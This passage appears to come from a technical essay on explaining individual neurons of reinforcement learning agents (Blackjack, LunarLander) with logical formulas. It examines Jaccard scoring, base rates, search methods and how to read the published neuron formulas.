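But the formula excludes only three sums, so most hands satisfy it. With an endless deck and thirteen equally likely ranks, four of which are worth 10, there are 13 × 13 = 169 equally likely opening hands. Six of them total 9, seven total 10 and eight total 11. None of these hands contains an ace, because an ace counts as 11. The formula is true for the other 148 hands, or 88%, so a neuron that was always on would score about 0.88 with it on opening hands.

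The states an agent meets in play are distributed differently. Each hit that doesn't end the hand adds another state, and most of these have sums of 12 or more, so the formula is probably true in slightly more than 88% of the states met in play. If each of the 280 possible states is counted once, the formula is true in 250 of them, and the always-on neuron would score 0.89. On any of these counts, the always-on neuron would score about as well as neuron 6.

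This doesn't show that neuron 6 is always on. In its first round, the search tries the negation of every atomic concept. If the revised vocabulary still had a concept for a sum of 1, the search tried its negation, which is always true. The best score it found was 0.89, so in that case neuron 6 is active in at most about 89% of the probing states. Neurons that behave very differently could still fit this result, as the table shows with two invented neurons in 1,000 states. The formula is true in 876 of those states, the same proportion as on opening hands.

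| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| States where the neuron is active | 780 | 880 |
| Neuron and formula both on | 780 | 827 |
| At least one on | 876 | 929 |
| Jaccard score | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Score of a formula that is always true | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Neuron active at sums of 9 to 11 | 0 of 124 | 53 of 124 |

Neuron A is never active at 9, 10 or 11, as the formula implies. Neuron B is active in 43% of those states, and its formula scores only 0.01 higher than a formula that is always true. The published score is equally consistent with both neurons. Reporting the base rate, or how often the neuron is active when the formula is false, would have shown whether neuron 6 is more like A or B.

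The problem is much smaller for a narrow formula. The formula for neuron 28 is true for only the 59 of 169 opening hands that total 17 to 21, so a neuron that was always on would score about 0.35 with it. Neuron 28 scores 0.92, which must reflect a real match.

### How the Jaccard score does in tests

Researchers have used many other measures to judge explanations of neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of them on image and language networks. For each measure, they damaged a correct explanation and checked whether its score fell.

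The missing-labels test removed half of a concept's positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. The extra-labels test added labels to random inputs until the concept had twice as many, to imitate an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same neuron. Both tests used real neurons and simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons every time.

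Five measures passed: the Jaccard score (also called IoU), the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard score, so the two always rank formulas in the same order.

These failures show why an overlap score needs to penalize both kinds of mistake. Recall, the share of the neuron's active states in which the formula is true, failed the extra-labels test because making a formula broader can never lower it. A formula that is always true has perfect recall. Precision, the share of the formula's true states in which the neuron is active, failed the missing-labels test because a formula can have perfect precision even if it is true in only one state, where the neuron is active. Plain accuracy failed both tests because the neuron and the concept are both off in most inputs.

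Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. The tests check whether a good explanation's score falls when someone damages the explanation, but not how high a bad explanation can score. The Jaccard score passes, but gives 0.82 to an unrelated neuron and formula that are each on in 90% of states.

The tests also didn't cover neurons like neuron 6. The simulated neurons were active on between 0.01% and 49.9% of inputs. The extra-labels test doubles a concept's labels, so as defined it can't be used for a concept that is true for more than half of inputs. For the real neurons in two hidden layers, the researchers counted only the strongest 0.5% of activations as on, whereas an agent's neuron with a threshold of zero can easily be on in most states.

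An equation in their appendix does cover such neurons. Suppose a formula becomes true in some randomly chosen states where it used to be false. Each of these states where the neuron is on adds to the overlap and raises the score, while each one where it is off lowers the score by adding to the number of states where the formula is true or the neuron is on. The score rises overall if, among the states where the formula was false, the ratio of "neuron on" to "neuron off" is greater than the current score.

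For a neuron that is active in 900 of 1,000 states, this ratio can be very high even if the formula is unrelated to the neuron. If an unrelated formula is true in 500 of the states, the neuron and formula are both on in 450 states and at least one is on in 950, so the score is 0.47. If the formula is then made true in another 250 states at random, the overlap grows by 225 and the denominator by only 25. The score rises to 675/975, or 0.69, although the formula is still unrelated to the neuron. The extra-labels test is meant to catch this kind of damage.

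### Correlation as a check

Correlation doesn't have this problem. If neuron and formula are both on in a share $r$ of the states, the correlation between their on/off vectors is

$$\rho = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The numerator is the actual overlap minus the overlap expected by chance, so it is zero for a formula unrelated to the neuron, whatever the base rates. For the ten states in the first table, $r$ is 0.3 and both base rates are 0.4, so the correlation is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58. For a formula that is always true, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. This is reasonable because a formula whose value never changes can't predict changes in a neuron's activity. Neurons A and B have identical Jaccard scores but correlations of 0.71 and 0.52.

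Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose correct label they knew, mostly in the final layers of image and language networks. They rated how well each measure scored correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Correlation averaged 0.88 and the Jaccard score 0.81. Part of the gap probably arises because they computed correlation from the full activation values and the Jaccard score from on/off vectors. They caution that hidden neurons, which have no known correct label, may behave differently.

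If an agent's neurons were scored using full activation values, the correlation should use the values after the ReLU. Otherwise, differences between negative activations could change a formula's score, even though they have no effect on the agent.

I would not replace the Jaccard score with correlation everywhere. The Jaccard score has a direct meaning that anyone can check by counting states, and its chance level is close to zero for a rarely active neuron. But once a neuron is active in more than about a third of the states, the score is hard to interpret unless a base rate or a correlation is reported with it.

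### What a single threshold leaves out

Changing the threshold can change the score even when the neuron and the formula stay the same. Both mismatches in the ten-state example have activations close to zero. The neuron is on in state 4, with an activation of 0.3, and off in state 6, with an activation of −0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 turns the neuron off in state 4 and increases the score from 0.6 to 0.75. Lowering it to −0.15 instead turns the neuron on in state 6 and increases the score to 0.8.

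Zero is still the natural threshold for these agents because of the ReLU. But the on/off vector ignores how strongly a neuron activates. A formula may therefore describe the neuron's influence better than its score suggests if it has many mismatches where the activation is just above zero, or worse if it misses a few very strong activations.

One remedy is to explain several ranges of activation separately, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did for image networks in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they searched for a formula of up to three concepts that is true where the unit's activation falls in that range.

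For some units, the formulas became more specific as the activation increased. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly narrow contexts. Unit 368 responded to a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different activation ranges, so a formula for its strongest activations alone would have missed most of the concepts it responds to. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and found related formulas in all five ranges for only about 15% of them, though they stress that this judgement is subjective.

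The average score was higher in the weakest activation range (0.27) than in the strongest (0.09), but 93% of the formulas in the weakest range were generic ones like "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got similar formulas from untrained networks and call them default labels, because the search falls back on them when activations are random. As with the Blackjack agent, the problem is base rates: weak activations and common colours both occur in nearly every image, so they overlap a lot without being related.

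Their results also suggest caution about setting the threshold at zero. In a network whose layer had no ReLU, 95% of the formulas for the middle range, which contained the activations near zero, were default labels. If agents are similar, a threshold of zero falls within the range where a neuron's activations are least meaningful. An agent's neuron might be weakly active whenever the lander is right of the pad, and strongly active only when it is also drifting further away. One formula with a zero threshold would include the position but not the drift. Separate formulas for weak and strong activations could include both, but each would be based on fewer states, and a reader would have to learn several formulas for each neuron.

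### Scoring on states the search has not used

The search tries many formulas and keeps the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. For example, a neuron has only 1,024 possible on/off patterns across ten states, so among several thousand formulas with random patterns, at least one would probably match any given neuron perfectly.

With 10,000 varied states, a perfect match by luck is no longer realistic, but a formula can still gain terms by luck. Suppose a formula scores 0.6, and joining a candidate term to it with OR would make it true in 12 more states. The neuron happens to be on in 9 of them and off in 3. The ratio of 9 to 3 is greater than 0.6, so the term raises the score and the search keeps it. In 12 new states of the same kind, the neuron might be on in 4 and off in 8. That ratio is below 0.6, so the term would lower the score there, and only new states like these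 can show that it was added by chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating an explanation on data not used to find it. Jiang and colleagues used separate states for building concepts and for probing. This prevents the interval boundaries from fitting chance patterns in the probing states, but the formulas can still fit them, and they report no formula scores on other states.

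For image models, *CoSy* creates new inputs for each explanation. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the proposed label, and the score is how often such a picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary control image does. *CoSy* also scores random labels as a baseline. For output neurons of one network, whose correct labels are known, the correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. However, a label that is too narrow can still score very well. For example, the label "dog" can score well for a neuron that responds to all pets, because every picture of a dog activates it.

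New data for testing a formula is easy to get, because the agent can play more, but the new states must come from new episodes. In LunarLander, the craft barely moves between steps, so neighbouring states have almost the same activations and satisfy almost the same concepts. Shuffling all the states and setting half aside for testing would leave most test states with a near-copy in the other half. A formula that fits a coincidence in one landing will then also fit the test states.

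It also means that 10,000 states contain less evidence than 10,000 independent states would. If a landing takes 250 steps, the states come from about 40 landings. A neuron active in 500 states meets the 5% cutoff, but all 500 could come from two landings in which the craft hovered for a long time. The safest approach is to keep each episode whole, search for formulas on some episodes and score them on the others, and check how much the score varies between episodes.

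Blackjack has the opposite problem. Episodes are only a few states long, but the same states recur often. With 280 possible states, a sample of 10,000 contains each one about 36 times on average. The network always gives the same activation for the same state, so scoring a formula on another copy of (20, 10, 0) gives no new evidence. Sampling is unnecessary here, because one can compute the neuron's activation in all 280 states and list every one where the formula is wrong.

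## How is the best-matching formula found?

Researchers usually find a neuron's formula with beam search, which builds formulas step by step and keeps only the best few at each step. Jiang and colleagues keep ten and limit each formula to five concepts. For a LunarLander neuron, they score about 3,000 of some 649 million possible formulas. Beam search is fast, but it can miss the best formula if the first part of that formula scores too low on its own to be kept.

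### A small example

As an example, an invented Blackjack neuron is active when the player's sum is 20 or 21 and the dealer does not show a 10. Of the 280 possible states, each counted once, 20 have a sum of 20 and 20 have a sum of 21. The dealer shows a 10 in four of these 40 states, so the neuron is active in 36. The table gives the Jaccard scores of some formulas that a search would try.

| Round | Formula | States where true | Neuron also active | Jaccard score |
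|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | sum is 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.47 |
| 1 | sum is 20 OR usable ace | 110 | 27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | sum is 20 AND NOT dealer shows 10 | 18 | 18 | 0.50 |
| 1 | sum is 20 OR sum is 21 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (sum is 20 OR sum is 21) AND NOT dealer shows 10 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |

The search starts from the atomic concepts. In round 1 it joins every concept to every other one, scores the results and keeps the ten best, which form the beam. "Sum is 20 OR sum is 21" scores highest, at 0.90. In round 2 the search attaches one more concept to each formula in the beam. Adding "AND NOT dealer shows 10" removes the four remaining mistakes and raises the score to 1, the maximum.

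Mu and Andreas introduced this kind of search to explain neurons, and they also used a beam of ten. In their published formulas, NOT applies to single concepts, such as "NOT football field" for the unit that responds to sports grounds. In their language experiment, they added a NEIGHBORS operator, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning. A similar operator for adjacent sums would shorten many Blackjack formulas, including the one for neuron 28, which lists five sums.

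### Two versions of the search

The revised paper by Jiang and colleagues gives pseudocode that handles NOT differently. In each round, the search joins the formulas in the beam to atomic concepts with AND or OR, or puts NOT in front of a whole formula. No single step attaches "AND NOT dealer shows 10". The search would have to negate "sum is 20 OR sum is 21", add the dealer's 10 with OR, and negate the result:

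$$\text{NOT}\,\big(\text{NOT}\,(P_{20}\ \text{OR}\ P_{21})\ \text{OR}\ D_{10}\big) = (P_{20}\ \text{OR}\ P_{21})\ \text{AND NOT}\ D_{10}$$

Here $P_{20}$ means that the player's sum is 20, and $D_{10}$ means that the dealer shows a 10. This takes three rounds instead of one, and the search would not get past the first. The negation of "sum is 20 OR sum is 21" is false in every state where the neuron is active, so it scores zero and drops out of the beam. Starting from "NOT dealer shows 10" doesn't work either, because that formula scores only 0.14 and drops out in round 1. A search that followed the pseudocode exactly would finish with a score of 0.90.

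The problem disappears if the starting set also contains the negation of every concept. Jiang and colleagues may well have done this, since they define formulas as combinations of atomic concepts "or their negations". Their formula for neuron 6, "the sum is not 9, not 10 and not 11", also suggests it, because under the revised pseudocode the search could reach that formula only through a pair such as "sum is 9 OR sum is 10", which hardly overlaps with the neuron. The code they link to would show whether they included the negations.

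In the February version, the search joins formulas in the beam to each other instead of to atomic concepts. Formulas can then double in length each round, from two concepts to four to eight, so the program needs a separate check to keep them to five. The advantage is that the search can combine two finished pairs. Suppose a LunarLander neuron is active when the craft moves towards the pad:

(right of the pad AND moving left) OR (left of the pad AND moving right)

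If the four combinations of side and direction are equally common, each half scores 0.5 and the whole formula scores 1. The February search can find the halves in round 1 and join them in round 2.

Adding one concept at a time cannot produce this formula. If the last concept were added with OR, it would have to make the formula true by itself. If it were added with AND or AND NOT, it would have to be able to make the formula false by itself. None of the four concepts does either. The best such a search can find with these concepts is a formula like "right of the pad OR moving right", which scores 0.67. The February search, however, can add a single concept in a later round only if that concept is still in the beam by itself.

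The order of construction also affects how to read a formula. Jiang and colleagues print the formula for neuron 60 without brackets: no usable ace AND 20 OR 21 AND dealer shows 10. It has at least three possible readings:

| Reading | 20, no ace, dealer shows 5 | 21 with an ace, dealer shows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Built from left to right: ((no ace AND 20) OR 21) AND dealer's 10 | false | true |
| AND before OR, as in most programming languages: (no ace AND 20) OR (21 AND dealer's 10) | true | true |
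| As their text describes it: 20 or 21, no ace, dealer's 10 | false | false |

Their score of 0.60 belongs to only one of these, and a reader who picks another one will predict the neuron wrongly.

### A formula that beam search misses

If the search can attach negated concepts, it can't miss the best formula with two concepts, because it tries every pair in round 1. With three concepts it can. Suppose a neuron is active when the lander is falling fast and is also far to the right or strongly tilted. In 1,000 invented states, the counts are:

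| | Falling fast | Not falling fast |
|---|---|---|
| Far right or strongly tilted | 100 (neuron active) | 300 |
| Neither | 50 | 550 |

The formula "(far right OR strongly tilted) AND falling fast" scores 1. To build it directly, the search must first keep the pair "far right OR strongly tilted". The neuron is active in 100 of the 400 states where that pair is true, so the pair scores only 0.25.

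"Falling fast" scores 0.67 by itself, and many pairs that contain it also beat 0.25. One such pair is "falling fast AND NOT X", where X is an unrelated concept that is true in a quarter of the states. It keeps 75 of the 100 active states and about 38 of the 50 mistakes, and scores 0.55. LunarLander has enough unrelated concepts to fill all ten places with such pairs, so the pair that leads to the perfect formula drops out.

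If a formula may repeat a concept, the search could also take an indirect route. It could start with "falling fast AND far right", add "OR strongly tilted" and then add "AND falling fast" again. But the intermediate formula is true whenever the lander is strongly tilted, even if it isn't falling fast. If that adds 150 states, the formula scores 100/250, or 0.40, and the search drops it too because other variations on "falling fast" score higher.

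The pseudocode makes such losses more likely because it doesn't exclude duplicates. It treats "A OR B" and "B OR A" as two formulas, and it also tries "A AND A" and "A OR A". A beam of ten may hold only four or five logically distinct formulas. Removing duplicates or widening the beam would help. With a beam of 100, the search would score about 17,000 formulas for each LunarLander neuron, which is still very little computation.

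### Trying every formula

Beam search may not be needed for a vocabulary this small. With 26 concepts, round 1 of the revised search scores 26 × 26 pairs with AND, the same number with OR, and 26 negations, for a total of 1,378 formulas. Each of the three later rounds joins ten formulas to the 26 concepts in two ways and adds ten negations, for another 530. The whole search therefore scores 2,968 formulas.

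La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for the number of possible explanations. They assume that all concepts in a formula are different, that the search adds them one at a time, and that it joins them with AND, OR or AND NOT. A formula with $k$ concepts then has 26 choices for the first concept, 25 for the second and so on, and three choices of operator at each of the $k-1$ joins:

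$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} 3^{\,k-1} \times 26 \times 25 \times \cdots \times (27-k)$$

| Length | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 1,950 |
| 3 | 140,400 |
| 4 | 9,687,600 |
| 5 | 639,381,600 |
| Total | 649,211,576 |

Many of these are equivalent, since "A OR B" and "B OR A" count separately here too. One ordinary computer can still check them all. It can store a concept's values on 10,000 states as 10,000 bits, which fit into 157 machine words of 64 bits. Combining two concepts, comparing the result with the neuron and counting the overlaps takes roughly 1,000 elementary operations, so checking every formula for one neuron takes about 650 billion. A processor core performs a few billion operations per second, so it would need a few minutes per neuron, or several hours for a layer of 64 neurons.

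Blackjack is even easier because there are only 280 different states to check, although the 33 concepts of the February version give 2.3 billion formulas. In LunarLander, allowing NOT before any concept, including the first, raises the number of formulas to 4.1 billion, which is still manageable. Raising the length limit from five concepts to six has a larger effect, adding another 40 billion formulas and increasing the time per neuron from minutes to hours.

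An exhaustive search also shows whether other formulas score nearly as well as the best one. If the best formula scores 0.71 and a formula with entirely different concepts scores 0.70, the data hardly favour one over the other, and readers should know about both. But chance inflates the top score among 649 million formulas more than the top score among 3,000, so it becomes more important to score the best formula on new episodes.

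One can also compute the highest score that a formula of any length could reach. Each LunarLander state falls into one of four intervals for each of six variables, and each of the two legs either touches the ground or doesn't. This gives at most 4⁶ × 2², or 16,384, different patterns, and no formula can separate two states with the same pattern. To find the highest possible score, one sorts the patterns by their ratio of active to inactive states, from highest to lowest, and adds them one by one while the next ratio exceeds the current score.

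Comparing this ceiling with the published formula's score shows why the formula doesn't match the neuron better. If the formula scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.65, the intervals don't suit the neuron. If the ceiling is 0.95, the concepts are good enough, but five of them are too few or the search missed a better combination. Patterns that occur only once or twice make the ceiling look too high, so this comparison needs a large sample.

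### Finding the best formula without trying them all

Exhaustive search is impractical for image networks. With 1,198 visual concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. In La Rosa and Gilpin's tests, ordinary beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula, because each comparison covers every location in a large set of images. At that speed, trying every formula for a single unit would take more than 50 years.

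They therefore developed a search that skips most formulas but still guarantees the best result. It calculates the highest score that a partly built formula could still reach and drops the formula if that is too low. To calculate this limit, they divide the image locations into two kinds. A unique element carries exactly one concept label, and a common element carries more than one. The Jaccard score then becomes

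$$J = \frac{I_U + I_C}{n + E_U + E_C}$$

where $n$ is the number of elements where the neuron is active. $I$ counts the elements where the formula is true and the neuron is active, and $E$ counts those where the formula is true but the neuron is inactive. The subscripts stand for unique and common elements.

The split helps because unique elements are easy to count. An element with only one label can't satisfy "A AND B", so AND removes all unique elements. OR adds the unique elements of both sides, and AND NOT keeps those of the left side. The search can therefore compute $I_U$ and $E_U$ from totals it already has, without processing the images again.

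For common elements, the totals give only a range. Suppose the neuron is active at 100 common elements, formula A is true at 60 of them, and concept B is true at 50.

| Combination | Fewest possible | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 60, if A includes all of B | 100, because 110 exceeds the total |
| A AND B | 10, because 60 + 50 is 10 more than 100 | 50, if A includes all of B |
| A AND NOT B | 10 | 50 |

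From these ranges, the search calculates the highest and lowest score that each unfinished formula could lead to, and it always continues with the most promising one. If one formula is sure to lead to at least 0.06 and another can reach at most 0.05, the search drops the second and everything that could be built from it. La Rosa and Gilpin prove for each of the three operators that the upper limits are never too low, so the search can't drop the best formula.

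The savings depend heavily on how much the concepts overlap. The table gives the average time per unit for a ResNet that classifies scenes, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam width of five.

| Concepts | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search guided by the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, no overlap | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 847, no overlap | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| 1,198, frequent overlap | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

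With overlapping concepts, the optimal search estimated scores for about 100 million formulas per unit but calculated the exact score of only 47 on average. The last column shows a beam search that uses the same estimates to decide which formulas to score. It returns the same formula as ordinary beam search, but much faster. La Rosa and colleagues had already sped up beam search with a method that encloses each concept in rectangles. That method guarantees only the best formula inside the beam, and it needs shapes in an image. The newer limits need only counts, so they could also work for an agent's states.

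### How often does beam search fall short?

La Rosa and Gilpin checked how often beam search had missed the optimal formulas, using the 1,198 overlapping concepts. The average scores below cover only the units where the two searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Units with a suboptimal formula | Mean score, beam search | Mean score, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
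| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The conference slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* add a fourth network, EfficientViT, at 26%.

The differences in score are tiny, but the formulas can mean different things. In about three quarters or more of the suboptimal cases in the table, the optimal formula contained different concepts. In others, only the structure differed. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with a score of 0.036, while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040. Only the optimal formula includes sinks that aren't white.

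Some pairs of formulas had exactly the same score. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although no image in the data shows one there. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only flowers in dining rooms, and the images can be used to test that. Formulas for agents can have the same problem. In "far left AND NOT far right", the exclusion adds no information because a lander cannot be in both places.

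These percentages don't carry over directly to LunarLander. Mistakes are less likely with a beam of ten and a vocabulary of 26 concepts than with a beam of five and 1,198 concepts, but formulas of five concepts make them more likely. An exhaustive search on the agent's neurons would give the actual figure.

### Why intervals are a hard case

The optimal search works best when many elements have only one label, but no element does when an agent's states are described by intervals. Every LunarLander state satisfies one interval for position, one for height and one for each of the other four continuous variables, so at least six concepts are true at once. In Blackjack, every state has a sum, a dealer's card and an ace status. Because every element has several labels, the search has to rely on ranges instead of exact counts. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that their search can slow down then, and give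 the language experiment of Mu and Andreas as an example.

For an agent, the upper limits do little to narrow the search until a formula has room for only one more concept. When there is room for two, the calculation assumes that an OR could add every active state the formula has missed, because some concept is true whenever the neuron is active. It also assumes that an AND or AND NOT could remove every state where the formula is wrong. The upper limit is then 1, so the search can't drop any formula.

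Interval concepts help the search in one way: two intervals of the same variable never overlap, so it can calculate their combinations exactly. That probably doesn't make up for the missing unique elements. With 26 concepts, trying everything is simpler and gives the same guarantee. The optimal search would become attractive for an agent with hundreds of concepts, but its limits would have to be improved first.

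### Decision trees as an alternative

A decision tree fitted to the neuron's on/off vector also produces a formula, and it needs no beam. The tree picks the condition that best separates active from inactive states and then repeats this within each of the two groups. For the neuron that beam search missed, the first condition would be "falling fast", which sets aside 850 inactive states. Suppose that 60 of the remaining 150 states are far right. All 60 are active. Of the other 90, the 40 with a strong tilt are active and the remaining 50 are not. Three conditions describe the neuron perfectly:

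(falling fast AND far right) OR (falling fast AND NOT far right AND strongly tilted)

This is the same as "falling fast AND (far right OR strongly tilted)". The tree succeeds because it searches for the next condition only among the 150 fast-falling states, where position and tilt are informative. Beam search compares "far right OR strongly tilted" with the neuron on all 1,000 states, where the two match poorly.

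Trees have trouble when two variables matter only together, as does the method that computes value-sensitive intervals. One example is the neuron that is active when the lander moves towards the pad. The February beam search finds this neuron's formula easily because part of it, "right of the pad AND moving left", already scores 0.5.

A tree can also choose its own thresholds, such as "sum above 16" for neuron 28, but this makes neurons harder to compare. A tree grown without a limit can become too long to read. Giving the tree the same interval concepts and limiting the length of the formula avoids both problems.

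Standard trees are also built to make few mistakes, not to reach a high Jaccard score. Suppose one of a tree's final groups contains 30 active and 40 inactive states. The tree labels the group inactive because most of its states are inactive. But if the formula scores 0.6 without this group, including it would raise the score, because its ratio of active to inactive states, 30/40, is more than 0.6. Relabelling the groups by this rule makes a tree's result comparable with that of a beam search.

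Researchers have fitted decision trees to neurons in robot policies and in OthelloGPT, but nobody appears to have compared trees with beam search on the neurons of the same reinforcement learning agent. The comparison would need little computing. Both methods could use the same states, 26 concepts and five-term limit. New episodes could be used to score the resulting formulas, and an exhaustive search would show how far each method falls short of the best formula.

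## What have the formulas said about trained agents?

In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues print complete formulas for eight neurons, five from a Blackjack agent and three from a LunarLander agent. Seven of the eight score between 0.79 and 0.999, and several match distinctions that a good player or pilot would make. The short English descriptions beside the formulas are less reliable, and those for neurons 60 and 41 don't fit their formulas.

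### Blackjack

The table leaves out neuron 6, whose high score may come mostly from its base rate. The last column is the weight to sticking minus the weight to hitting.

| Neuron | Formula | Score | Weight to stick | Weight to hit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.16 | +0.21 |
| 13 | sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.79 | −0.81 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
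| 17 | dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.89 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| 60 | no usable ace AND 20 OR 21 AND dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 | +0.12 |

Jiang and colleagues read neuron 28 as a detector of safe hands that promotes sticking, neuron 13 as a detector of weak hands that promotes hitting, and neuron 17 as a detector of a strong dealer. As with neuron 28, chance can't explain the scores of neurons 13 and 17. On opening hands, a neuron that was always on would score about 0.15 with neuron 13's formula and 0.54 with neuron 17's.

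Neuron 13 has negative weights to both actions, but it makes the agent more likely to hit. In the state (6, 9, 0), its activation of 2.042 subtracts 1.65 from the score of sticking and 0.71 from the score of hitting. The resulting shift of 0.94 in favour of hitting is large, since rewards in Blackjack run from −1 to 1. The neuron also lowers the agent's overall estimate of the hand, which makes sense for a 6 against a dealer's 9.

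A neuron with equal weights to both actions would change the estimate without affecting which action the agent chooses. None of these neurons is like that, but *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a possible case in a PPO agent trained on the Atari game Pong. Only three neurons are active in the layer that feeds both the agent's policy and its value estimate. One of them, neuron 54, hardly distinguishes between the agent's actions but has a correlation of 0.52 with the value estimate, and the paper classifies it as a value encoder. Ablating it still reduced the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. A PPO agent doesn't use its value estimate to pick actions during play, so neuron 54 must also influence the policy, presumably in combination with the other two.

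Jiang and colleagues write that the Blackjack neurons align with standard card-counting strategies, but they presumably mean basic strategy, a fixed table that gives the best action for each hand and dealer's card. Card counters keep track of the cards already dealt, which can't help here because the environment draws from an infinite deck, as Gymnasium's *Training an Agent* explains. In basic strategy, roughly, a player without a usable ace should hit on 11 or less, stick on 17 or more, and choose based on the dealer's card from 12 to 16.

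Neuron 17 suits these in-between hands. A player who sticks on 12 to 16 wins only if the dealer goes bust. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the chance of this falls from 42% when the dealer shows a 6 to 26% when the dealer shows a 7, and the formula's boundary lies between those two cards.

The dealer is least likely to go bust, at 12%, when showing an ace, but the formula doesn't include aces. It had room for them, since it has four terms and the limit is five. Adding "dealer shows an ace" with OR would have raised the score if the neuron were active in more than 47% of the states with an ace, so it is presumably active in fewer. "Strong dealer" is therefore too broad a name, because the neuron seems to miss the strongest card. The cause may be that the environment represents an ace as 1. If the network receives the card as a number, a neuron needs only one threshold to be active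 from 7 upwards, but it needs a more complicated function to be active at 1 as well.

### Did the length limit cut formulas short?

The formulas for neurons 28 and 13 use all five permitted terms, so either neuron could also be active at sums that the limit kept out of its formula.

Neuron 28's score of 0.92 makes this unlikely. At that score, the states where the neuron is on but the formula is false can number at most 9% of the states where the formula is true. Of the 169 equally likely opening hands, 59 total 17 to 21, so at most about five others could activate the neuron. Thirteen opening hands total 16, so the neuron is active in at most 39% of them. Adding a sixth term for 16 would raise the score only if the neuron were active in more than 48% of them. Sums of 12 to 15 are more common than 16, so terms for them are even less likely to raise the score. The margin is narrow, and these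 figures are approximate because the states met in play are distributed somewhat differently from opening hands.

Neuron 13 is less clear. Later in the paper, Jiang and colleagues shorten its formula to a sum of at most 10. But sums in Gymnasium's version start at 4, so "at most 10" would need seven terms, including 4 and 5, which the printed formula omits. If the neuron were active at exactly those seven sums, the printed formula would match it on 25 of 28 opening hands and score 0.89. The reported score is 0.79, so the neuron must not be active at exactly those sums.

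The neuron probably isn't active at every sum up to 11 either, although a player can't go bust by hitting on 11. Such a neuron would score 0.69 with the range 6 to 10 but 0.83 with 7 to 11, because 11 comes up more often than 6, so the search would have returned 7 to 11. Listing how often the neuron is active at each sum from 4 to 21 would show which sums activate it, without any formula.

### Neuron 60

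Jiang and colleagues describe neuron 60 as active when the player holds 20 or 21 without a usable ace against a dealer's 10. They suggest that it lowers the agent's estimate in hands that are almost lost, since both of its outgoing weights are negative. The formula is missing brackets, and the number of states it covers depends on where they go.

| Brackets | States where true, of 280 | Which hands |
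|---|---|---|
| no ace AND (20 OR 21) AND dealer's 10 | 2 | 20 or 21 without an ace, against a 10 |
| ((no ace AND 20) OR 21) AND dealer's 10 | 3 | the same, plus 21 with an ace against a 10 |
| (no ace AND 20) OR (21 AND dealer's 10) | 12 | 20 without an ace against any card, and any 21 against a 10 |

The paper contains evidence for more than one reading. In the LunarLander formulas, an OR that comes before an AND has brackets around it. These brackets would be unnecessary if formulas were read from left to right, so AND seems to take precedence over OR. For neuron 60, that gives the version with 12 states. But the revised search adds one concept at a time, so it can build either of the other versions but not this one, whose last step joins two pairs.

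None of these hands is close to lost. A player who sticks on 21 can't lose, and against a dealer's 10 will win 89% of the time and draw the rest. A player who sticks on 20 against a 10 wins 55% of the time, draws 34% and loses 11%.

But hitting almost always loses. Without a usable ace, a player with 20 goes past 21 on any card except an ace, and a player with 21 does so on every card. Neuron 60 lowers the score of hitting more than the score of sticking, so it correctly favours sticking. The condition about the ace also fits, because a usable ace protects a player who hits but makes no difference to one who sticks.

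Neuron 60 may lower the score of sticking to correct an estimate that is too high. Sticking on 20 earns 0.43 on average against a 10, compared with 0.76 against a 9, but neuron 28 raises the score of sticking for high hands whatever the dealer shows. Neuron 60 could bring the estimate back down when the dealer has a 10. Adding up every neuron's contribution in these few states would show whether this is right.

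The formula for neuron 60 in the Blackjack agent has a score of 0.60, which means that the neuron and its formula disagree in 40% of the states where at least one of them is on. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the Blackjack results that their method can extract exact symbolic rules from the agent, but that claim is too strong for this neuron.

### LunarLander: legs and regions

Neuron 19 has the simplest of the eight formulas, "both legs touch the ground." The formula scores 0.984, so it disagrees with the neuron in about 16 of every 1,000 states where the neuron is active or the formula is true. In the example with both legs down, the neuron's activation is about 7.9. The formula uses no intervals, so it doesn't depend on how the continuous variables were divided.

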